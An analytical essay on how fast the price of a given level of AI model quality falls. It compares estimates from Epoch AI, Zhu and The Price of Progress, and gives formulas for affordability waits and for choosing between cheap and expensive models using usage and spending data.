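People who can't afford a frontier model's long answers can wait for a cheaper model that does equally well. The wait depends on how fast prices fall, and published estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different prices, periods and sets of models.

### Price per token, per question and per completed task

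The usual method is to fix a score on a test and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, even when that model changes.

Price per token is the easiest measure to follow because companies publish it, but it leaves out how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per question, while a newer one costs $2 per million and uses 10,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price per question has doubled, from 1 cent to 2 cents.

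The price of a solved question also depends on the success rate. If the older model solves half the questions and the newer one solves 90%, and the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, a solved question costs 2 cents with the older model and 2.2 cents with the newer one. For an agent, the price of a completed task also includes whatever else the agent uses, such as computer time for running experiments.

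In 2025, Epoch AI published an early estimate of how fast the price per token of reaching a given score had fallen on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. Across all the tests, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score a model had to reach. The fastest falls had happened in the most recent year, and Epoch wasn't sure they would last.

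Some of those series were also very short. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the price of matching GPT-4o's performance fell 62-fold between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. At that rate, it would fall more than a thousandfold in a year. Epoch's rates are lower because it fits a line through all the models instead of comparing the first with the last.

At that time, accounting for the number of tokens a model used made little difference to the measured fall in price. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold a year, according to a passage from Epoch's analysis quoted on the blog Simian Words. Reasoning models made the difference between price per token and cost per test much more important.

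### Epoch's estimate of 13-fold a year

In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a new estimate that accounts for the number of tokens. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five tests with results going back to 2023: the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics competition, FrontierMath's three easier tiers, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each score and date, they calculated the cost of the cheapest model then able to reach that score.

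The cost fell by an average of 47% each quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53^4) remains after four quarters, a 13-fold fall. The table converts Epoch's other quarterly rates in the same way.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7- to 9-fold |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
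| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 5-fold |

The last two rows are averages over the five tests, only three of which show the slowdown. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though they didn't test this. Another plausible reason is that companies often set records with large models on expensive settings, which leaves a lot of room for savings.

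The most striking example is GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model from July 2026, matched that score for $0.0004 a question, or 725 times less. Epoch rescales the scores so that the 25% a model would get by guessing counts as zero, so a score of 75% means getting 81.25% of the questions right.

Pplware puts o3's release on 31 January 2025, but that was the release date of the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* also dates the $0.30 figure to spring 2025. The fall therefore took about 15 months rather than almost 18. That works out to about 190-fold a year over 15 months, or 80-fold a year over 18, and both rates are far faster than Epoch's average.

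Much of the saving comes from using fewer tokens. Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens by late July, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. At that price, $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens. At o3's launch price of $40 per million, $0.30 buys about 7,500. If Epoch used these prices, the price per token fell 33-fold and the number of tokens fell 22-fold. This ignores the small cost of reading the question.

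By Epoch's figures, the cost of AI has fallen about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the cost of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is loose because the other series follow the price of a fairly uniform product over decades, while Epoch has three years of test results. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI prices Epoch shows for earlier years are extrapolations.

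### Cheaper at every level, but more expensive at the top

*The Price of Progress* also measures the cost of running whole tests, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It covers GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and concentrates on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, it fits the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · (score, suitably transformed) + β₂ · time

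in which β₂ shows how fast the cost of a given score changes. The result is a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is much less certain, because it comes from only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond. When the analysis includes every model, and not only the best value at each date, prices fall at a little over half that rate.

Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, as in Epoch's study. They fell 31-fold a year among models with the best GPQA Diamond results and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest.

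Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Each new frontier model was larger or wrote longer answers than the last, so it cost more to test, even though the previous year's best score could now be matched cheaply. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles mentioned at the start.

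To estimate how much of the progress depended on this spending, the study fits the trend in scores over time with and without holding cost constant. Holding cost constant halves the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond but makes much less difference on the other two tests. The smaller effect seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer answers brought most of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME, but he compared the number of tokens used by one early pair of models. *The Price of Progress* compares dollars across many models, including small reasoning models that generate many tokens at a low price.

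Frontier costs may not keep rising 3- to 18-fold a year. The data start before the first reasoning models and end after such models had become standard, so they include a one-time change from short answers to long ones.

### Zhu's much slower estimate

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looks at the whole price list instead of the cheapest offer. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests. The main equation is

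log(price per token) = α + β · capability + δ(month)

β measures how much more companies charge for a more capable model. δ is the part of the price that depends only on the month, so when δ falls, the same capability has become cheaper. Zhu re-estimates the equation over successive 13-month periods, because the extra charge for capability shrinks over time.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. All of the decline came from companies selling better models at similar prices.

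This also explains why the decline was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when Zhu's data first include cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Zhu finds no fall between January and July 2026, although the margin of error allows for a moderate one.

Zhu's estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. Six of the ten tests that connect older models with newer ones gave results consistent with leaked questions. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated gaps in capability between them. With the new gaps, companies seem to charge less for extra capability. Zhu uses that charge to value the improvement in the models on sale, so the estimated fall in price is also smaller. Under one method, it is 32% a year instead of 59%. Leaked questions could also distort Epoch's results, because a cheap model trained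 on the answers can reach a score that it otherwise couldn't.

Zhu can't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell, but this isn't evidence that it stayed the same. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token count, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest at each level, so Zhu can't use them to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

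### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, 2026 | Cost per question of the cheapest model at a fixed score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a test run for the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
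| Zhu | List price per token of all models, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons why its result is lower than Epoch's first estimate. It counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaves out the earliest period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and includes almost ten times as many models per test. The remaining gap with Epoch's newer estimate is small. That estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, starts earlier, uses mostly different tests, and includes the cheap models of mid-2026.

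The gap between Epoch and Zhu is harder to explain. It arises partly because Zhu averages over models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose, but even the price per token of the cheapest capable model falls just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu, depending on the capability required. Zhu's prices per token also leave out any saving from shorter answers, which may have been 22-fold in the GPQA example. Finally, Zhu requires general capability, estimated from many tests together, and a small model can match an expensive one on a single test long before it matches it on all of them.

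The period Zhu studied also ends in July 2026, just as several companies were changing their prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks that summer. Adding August raises Zhu's estimate of the yearly fall to 52%, but Zhu doesn't trust the August data because the prices came from a different source.

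None of these studies measures what customers pay. Data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, show that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% in about six months, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September (Fortune, 2026). But frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the saving came from buying weaker models and not from a lower price for the same quality.

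### What makes prices fall

Better training is the best-established cause, and it works largely by letting smaller models reach the same quality. In one example from Epoch's price table, both models' sizes are public. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and scored 43.9% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost $0.08 in September 2024 and scored 64%. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model about 3 billion, so the Llama model needs roughly 58 times less arithmetic per token. Its price was 750 times lower. Size therefore explains a factor of about 58, and chips, software and profit margins together explain the remaining factor of about 13.

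*The Price of Progress* separates the causes of falling prices across the market. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The study divides the annual fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a fall of about threefold a year, which the study attributes to better methods in a broad sense, including better training data, distillation and sparse models.

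That leaves a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 a year for hardware and competition combined. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate Nesov used, shrinking margins account for a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. This division is rough because it assumes that hosting companies' margins on open models stayed constant and that open and closed models improved in the same way.

Software for running models has also improved. A common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. When a chip serves few users, halving the size of each weight nearly halves the time per token. Outsiders can't tell how much closed models gain from this, because companies don't publish how they run them.

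Newer chips may help more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first growth factor is about 1.8 times the second because Epoch's new measure also counts memory and communication between chips. Both figures describe total capacity, including the many chips that companies added, so they don't show how much cheaper each answer became.

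Using fewer tokens also lowers the cost of a query, but price per token doesn't reflect this saving. The size of the saving depends on the test and on each model's setting. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch found a large saving, while the AI Security Institute found no clear one.

Margins are the least understood cause. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026. By 30 July it cost $0.20 and $1.20. Three weeks is too short to redesign a model or replace a generation of chips. OpenAI may have found a more efficient way to run Luna, but a fivefold cut that quick looks mostly like a pricing decision. Either the first price included a large margin or the second is close to cost or below it, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing OpenAI's costs.

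The price cut also affects Epoch's best-known example. At Luna's launch price, $0.0004 would buy fewer than 70 output tokens, so Epoch almost certainly used the lower price. Without the cut, the 725-fold fall would have been about 145-fold.

### How long until a capability is affordable

Suppose a capability costs k times what a customer can pay, and its price falls r-fold every year. It becomes affordable after

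12 · ln(k) / ln(r) months

An agent might be worth $1 per task to a company when the only model able to do the work costs $30 per task. At Epoch's average rate, where r is 13, the company has to wait 12 × 3.40 / 2.56, or about 16 months, for the price to fall to $1. The table shows how the wait depends on the rate.

| Fall per year | Source of the rate | Wait if the price is 30 times too high |
|---|---|---|
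| 31-fold | Highest GPQA scores in *The Price of Progress* | 12 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch's average | 16 months |
| 10-fold | Upper end of *The Price of Progress* | 18 months |
| 5-fold | Lower end of *The Price of Progress* | 25 months |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's main estimate | More than 6 years |

Epoch's figures imply a shorter wait for a capability that a model has only just reached. If the quarterly fall in price slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the price drops 30-fold in just under a year. For someone who starts waiting two years after the first model reached that level, the same drop would take more than two years at the slower rate.

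These calculations are most reliable for tasks that resemble the tests, at a level some model has already reached. If no model can do a task at any price, there is no starting price to reduce. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models for the tests, that a good score isn't the same as useful work, and that customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears.

A cheap model can also match an expensive one on most of what a customer needs and fail on the rest. Kaliaperumal compared Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship released eleven weeks earlier at five times Luna's launch price. By OpenAI's own figures, Luna was better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5% on a test of recalling details from very long documents. A law firm that needs to search long contracts therefore couldn't get GPT-5.5's quality from Luna at a fifth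 of the price.

Some causes of the fall in price will run out. A company can give up a large profit margin only once, and if a price is below cost, the company will eventually have to raise it or find savings elsewhere. Answers can't keep getting shorter either. If Luna already answers a difficult science question in about 330 tokens, another 22-fold reduction would leave 15. Better training and better chips could keep lowering prices for longer, though more slowly than prices have fallen recently.

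The formula also covers only the model's share of a task's cost. If experiments make up 80% of an agent's bill, as they did in some of METR's runs, even a free model would cut the total by only a fifth.

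## Which improvements are worth paying for

The price of a given level of quality falls over time, but someone with work to do today has to choose from the models on sale now. A buyer who can spend three cents on a task has different choices from one who can spend three dollars, and one of them may see rapid progress in a month when the other sees none.

### Quality at a fixed budget

Let Q(c, t) be the best quality available at date t for at most c per query, measured by the highest score that any model on sale achieves at a setting within that price. The record score in the headlines is Q with no limit on c.

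A larger budget can't lower Q, because nobody has to spend all of it. Q usually rises over time, but it falls if a company raises a price or withdraws a model that has no equal. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) mentions that Claude Fable 5 was suspended under export controls for three weeks, until 1 July 2026. Q was probably lower during those weeks for buyers with large budgets.

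In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced per-task measures alongside the scores in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The table gives scores and average costs from July and early August, with each model on its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.54 |
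| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | About $0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at its launch price | 51 | About $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | About $0.03 |

The top three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) and their costs from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The costs for Terra and Luna are less certain. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) puts them about 50% and 80% below Sol's. But it also puts Sol's cost at a third of Fable 5's, whereas the later figures imply 56%. If the one-third figure is right, all three OpenAI models would cost about 40% less than the table shows.

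A buyer could get a score of 61 for $3 per task, at least 55 for $1 and about 50 for five cents. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, the record rose by one point, which Artificial Analysis treats as a tie, but the best score available for $2 or less per task did not change.

DeepSeek's new model had the opposite effect. On a chart Willison describes, models of similar or lower quality cost ten times as much, though DeepSeek's model did not set a new quality record. OpenAI also improved the quality available on a small budget without releasing a new model, by cutting Luna's price by a factor of five at the end of July. If Luna still used the same number of tokens, its cost per task fell to about six cents.

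The differences can be much larger on a single test. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the abstract puzzles on which OpenAI tested o3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Knoop's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025) also reports scores of 37.6% at $2.20 and 54% at $30. The contest score is only roughly comparable with these, because contestants built their systems for this one test and ran them on a separate private set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

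Whether quality has plateaued can be answered only for a given budget. The July scores can't be extended to the end of the year. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but it used version 5 of the index, which has different tests. Globaia notes that only the newest models were re-scored on this version.

### When the more expensive model pays

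Suppose a correct result is worth V to the buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. A model that costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p then brings an average gain of pV − c. A second model that costs more and succeeds more often is the better choice when

V > (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

In words, a correct result has to be worth more than the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success.

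Suppose a cheap model succeeds 80% of the time at $0.02 per query and an expensive one succeeds 90% of the time at $0.80. The expensive model costs $0.78 more and raises the chance of success by 0.10, so it is worth using only if a correct result is worth more than $7.80 ($0.78 / 0.10). A correctly sorted email is almost certainly not worth that much, but a correct contract clause may well be.

If only the expensive model's price falls 13-fold, to about six cents, the break-even value falls 19-fold, to about $0.42. It falls more than the price does because it depends on the difference between the two models' prices. If both prices fall 13-fold, the break-even value is $0.60.

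The rule also explains how a better model can lose customers to a worse one. Suppose the two models improve to 98% and 99% and keep their original prices. The expensive model is now only one percentage point more likely to succeed, so the break-even value rises to $78. The expensive model has improved and is still the better of the two, but fewer buyers have a reason to pay for it.

The rule doesn't strictly apply to the July scores, because a point on the Artificial Analysis index isn't a percentage point of success, but treating it as one gives a rough estimate. Moving from DeepSeek's model to Sol would then be worth paying for on tasks worth more than about $17, and moving from Sol to Opus 5 on tasks worth more than about $25. There is no reason to choose Fable 5 over Opus 5 on these figures, though Fable 5 might be better at a particular job.

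### Checking, delay and undetected errors

The price of the model is often the smallest part of the cost. If the buyer checks every result and tries again after a failure, with the same chance of success each time, an accepted result costs on average

(price per attempt + cost of checking) / chance of success

When a computer checks the results for free, the cheap model in the example costs 2.5 cents per accepted result and the expensive one costs 89 cents. When a person does each check for $10, the totals are $12.53 and $12.00, so the expensive model is the better buy. The two models cost the same when a check costs $6.22, which is a little over six minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour.

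In practice, a model that fails at a task will often fail again, so it makes more sense to send only the cheap model's failures to the expensive one. If the expensive model can do everything the cheap one can, this succeeds 90% of the time and costs an average of 18 cents per task, compared with 80 cents for using the expensive model on every task. The saving disappears once a check costs more than $3.10, because a fifth of the tasks need checking twice.

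Counting waiting time as a cost usually favours the cheaper model. If an employee whose time costs a dollar a minute waits three minutes longer for the expensive model, the extra cost rises from $0.78 to $3.78 and the break-even value rises to $37.80. Speeds differ a good deal. In early December, the fastest model on Artificial Analysis's list, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, took half a minute per task, while GPT-6.1 Terra, also on low, took 1.2 minutes.

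The better model is more worth paying for when errors go unnoticed. If using a wrong result costs the buyer L, V + L replaces V in the rule. If a correct result is worth $2 and errors cost nothing, the cheap model earns $1.58 per task and the expensive one $1.00. If each undetected error costs $7, the cheap model earns $0.18 and the expensive one $0.30. If errors cost much more than that, both models lose money, and the buyer shouldn't use either without checking its results.

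Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from software applications to AI models, sees a similar pattern in its customers' spending. In its report on May 2026, Vercel (2026) says that personal assistants and coding agents use cheap tokens, while recruiting and back-office work uses expensive ones. The company's interpretation is that a use's share of cost reflects how expensive a wrong answer is, but it doesn't see what errors cost its customers.

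### Most tokens are cheap, most dollars are not

Usage data seem to support opposite conclusions depending on whether one counts tokens or dollars. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, four labs that release open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens, up from 11% in April, but received only 8.6% of the spending. Anthropic handled 30% of the tokens and received 65% of the spending, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other providers. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

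Vercel concludes that buyers decide what level of model a task needs, then look for the lowest price at that level. The changes during July fit this fairly well. The average price per token fell 13.6%, entirely because customers sent more work to cheaper models. But a quarter of the larger users paid at least 20% more per token than in June, mostly those that had paid less than average. Spending on open-weight models more than doubled, and nearly all of that growth went to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel values all requests at list prices, so its spending figures leave out discounts.

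Open-weight models' share of tokens on one gateway had reached 62% by 22 August, a record for that gateway, according to *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Constellation Research, which published the report, cautions that the figure covers only one gateway. Customers there can change models by editing a line of code, so they are likely to switch sooner than most.

Payments data give a much lower figure. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) counts businesses that pay for platforms offering many models, which is a rough stand-in for open-weight use. In June, 5.8% of businesses that spent anything on AI paid for such a platform. The median business in this group spent $248 per employee that month, about 23 times the median for all AI customers, and 96.4% of the group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Heavy users seem to be adding cheap models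 for some of their work rather than replacing the expensive ones.

A September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research found a share between these figures. Open-weight models handled more than a third of the companies' tokens, up from 23% a year earlier, and respondents expected 41% within another year (as cited in Bloomberg Opinion, 2026).

Evidence from earlier in 2026 suggested the opposite. YipitData, a market research company, found that large cloud customers were moving more of their tokens to high-end models. In a survey of technology executives by the venture capital firm a16z, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, while many of OpenAI's customers had stayed with older models that "work well enough". The open-weight models that later took a share of spending on agents weren't yet on sale, so buyers may have changed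 their behaviour because their options changed.

### Where the investors' figures come from

Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, writes that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, which offers many models, come from models that are not state of the art. He adds that six popular models deliver about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

Tunguz counts a model as near the state of the art if its Artificial Analysis score is within 10% of that week's best. The 84% covers only the most popular models on OpenRouter from November 2025 to May 2026, while the 77% comes from a single week in August. The 77% is also a ratio of index scores, and a model with 77% of the top score may fail all of the hardest tasks. Tunguz acknowledges that the data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

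The price comparison uses $20 per million tokens for Fable 5, but the price is about $10 in Ramp's data, which he cites in the same post. At that price, the six models cost 5% as much as Fable 5 rather than 2.5%, which is still very cheap.

The same bias affects other figures from OpenRouter. Tunguz attributes 69.1% of the tokens he could classify there to open-weight models, and DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a report that Chinese models had come to account for more than 60% of the service's usage. That report also says OpenRouter tracks only a fraction of the world's AI use. These numbers describe developers who shop around for each request, so they can't be applied to the whole market.

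### Spending on the most expensive models

Fable 5's release tested how much businesses would pay for a small lead. A month later, the model accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable 5 had shown the upper limit of what businesses would spend.

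That was too strong a conclusion to draw from a single month. Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, second to Opus 4.8. Nine in ten teams using it that month had not used it before.

In September, frontier models accounted for 45% of the tokens used by Ramp's customers, down from August but still higher than at the start of July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all staff, and told Ramp that it performed well enough. Yet the most expensive model families (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) still made up 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

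A few very large customers have cut back. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft and Meta reduced their internal use of Claude to save money, but they switched to their own systems, which few other companies could do. The Decoder (2026) reports that Uber had used up its AI budget for 2026. These customers found the cost too high for the amount they were using, which is weak evidence about whether the models had stopped improving.

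Fortune reported that the top 1% of spenders had cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The figure came from Ramp, which has since revised the series to include more AI suppliers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* put spending in this group at $9,873 per employee in July and $9,568 in September, and by October it was about $10,200. The revised figures still show a fall in August, but it lasted only a month or two.

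Total spending on tokens has been flatter. It jumped 42% in July and then grew just 1.5% across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October, overall AI spending rose 1.65% while the average price per token fell 21%. If token spending grew at about the same rate, businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens for almost the same money. Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to price cuts on frontier models and efficiency gains across the market. Use and quality can therefore rise while spending stays flat, although flat spending is bad for companies that have borrowed against growing revenue.

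Spending also varies widely between businesses, which averages don't show. In October, the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee. The top 1% spent about 600 times as much and supplied 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Ramp expects this kind of work to go to cheaper, faster models.

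### Raffel and Ball on "good enough"

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) gives the case for stopping at a cheaper level of quality by comparing language models to airliners. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, many people expected supersonic travel. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the Boeing 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and inconvenience. Raffel asks whether the same could happen to language models, whose training costs grow about fivefold a year.

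Raffel doubts that better models add much where current ones already help, and asks whether a model needs to solve research problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe. He also retells Willison's experience of asking Fable to fix a small bug in a user interface. Fable built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He recommends putting more effort into shrinking models that are already good enough and building better software around them.

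Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, takes the opposite view. He argues that people have been calling models good enough since GPT-4 and have repeatedly been wrong.

Raffel and Ball are partly talking about different things. Raffel is right about many individual tasks. Once a cheap model nearly always succeeds at a task, a more expensive one is very hard to justify under the buyer's rule, even if it can do research mathematics. Breunig's automated pipelines reached that point in 2024. Ball is considering everything people might use a model for. A better model can make new tasks worthwhile, and these are hard to foresee, so Raffel's difficulty in imagining large benefits is weak evidence that there won't be any. Agents are an example. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens. Agents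 write far more per task than chatbots do, so their share of the work is smaller than that.

The airliner comparison also leaves out the fall in prices. Supersonic flight stayed expensive, whereas a given quality of model has become many times cheaper within a year or two. Most buyers can therefore wait and get today's frontier quality for less. But Raffel's point that somebody has to pay for it first is harder to answer. If there are too few early buyers to cover the cost of training, the improvements that others are waiting for won't arrive.

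Ball's record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares all models good enough, but it doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will fail. It is also of almost no help to a company choosing a model for invoices.

### Small gains that open up new work

In January 2026, Willison (2026) thought GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released around November 2025, had improved only incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. In May he told a programmers' conference that coding agents had crossed a quality threshold in November and could now do real work, according to sahilds1 (2026) in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison*.

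A simple calculation shows why usefulness can change so abruptly. Suppose an agent's success saves a programmer $60 of work. Reviewing the result costs $20 whether or not it is right, and clearing up after a failure costs another $20. Ignoring the price of the model, the average gain from using the agent is

60p − 20 − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 40

The agent breaks even when it succeeds half the time. If it improves from 20% to 45%, the programmer still loses money by using it and may well report no progress. If it then improves from 45% to 55%, the loss of $4 per task becomes a gain of $4, and the programmer has reason to use it for every such task. Many programmers have similar tasks, so a small rise in average quality can change the habits of a whole profession within a few months.

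A small rise in overall test scores can accompany a large improvement on one kind of task. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 56, 59 and 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, they scored 1.5%, 7.8% and 30.2% (the first two figures are from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). For work of that kind, Claude Opus 4.8 would have been of little use and Claude Opus 5 of some use, though their overall scores were only five points apart.

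Willison's account is one programmer's experience with the new agents on projects he chose himself, but some of his examples come from other people's work. One example in Willison (2026) is a change to Liquid, the template software that the e-commerce company Shopify uses, that made it 53% faster and cut memory allocations by 61%. In the title of a November 2026 post, he counted three such inflection points in twelve months.

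Useful agents still need people to supervise them. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, according to Freedom Bunker. That share should have risen if businesses were leaving agents to work on their own. Ramp's economists infer that employees start and supervise most of the work. Reviewing that work is therefore still a large part of an agent's cost, and a model that needs less review can be worth a much higher price per token.

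Cheaper models reach the same threshold later. By Tunguz's figures, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025 was about three-fifths of the August 2026 record, or roughly 37. DeepSeek's three-cent model scored 50. The comparison is approximate because the index has changed, but Raffel also cites many reports that recent open-weight models, with the right software around them, come close to the coding agents of late 2025 and run on ordinary consumer hardware. A programmer on a small budget may not have seen the jump that Willison noticed in November until the following summer.
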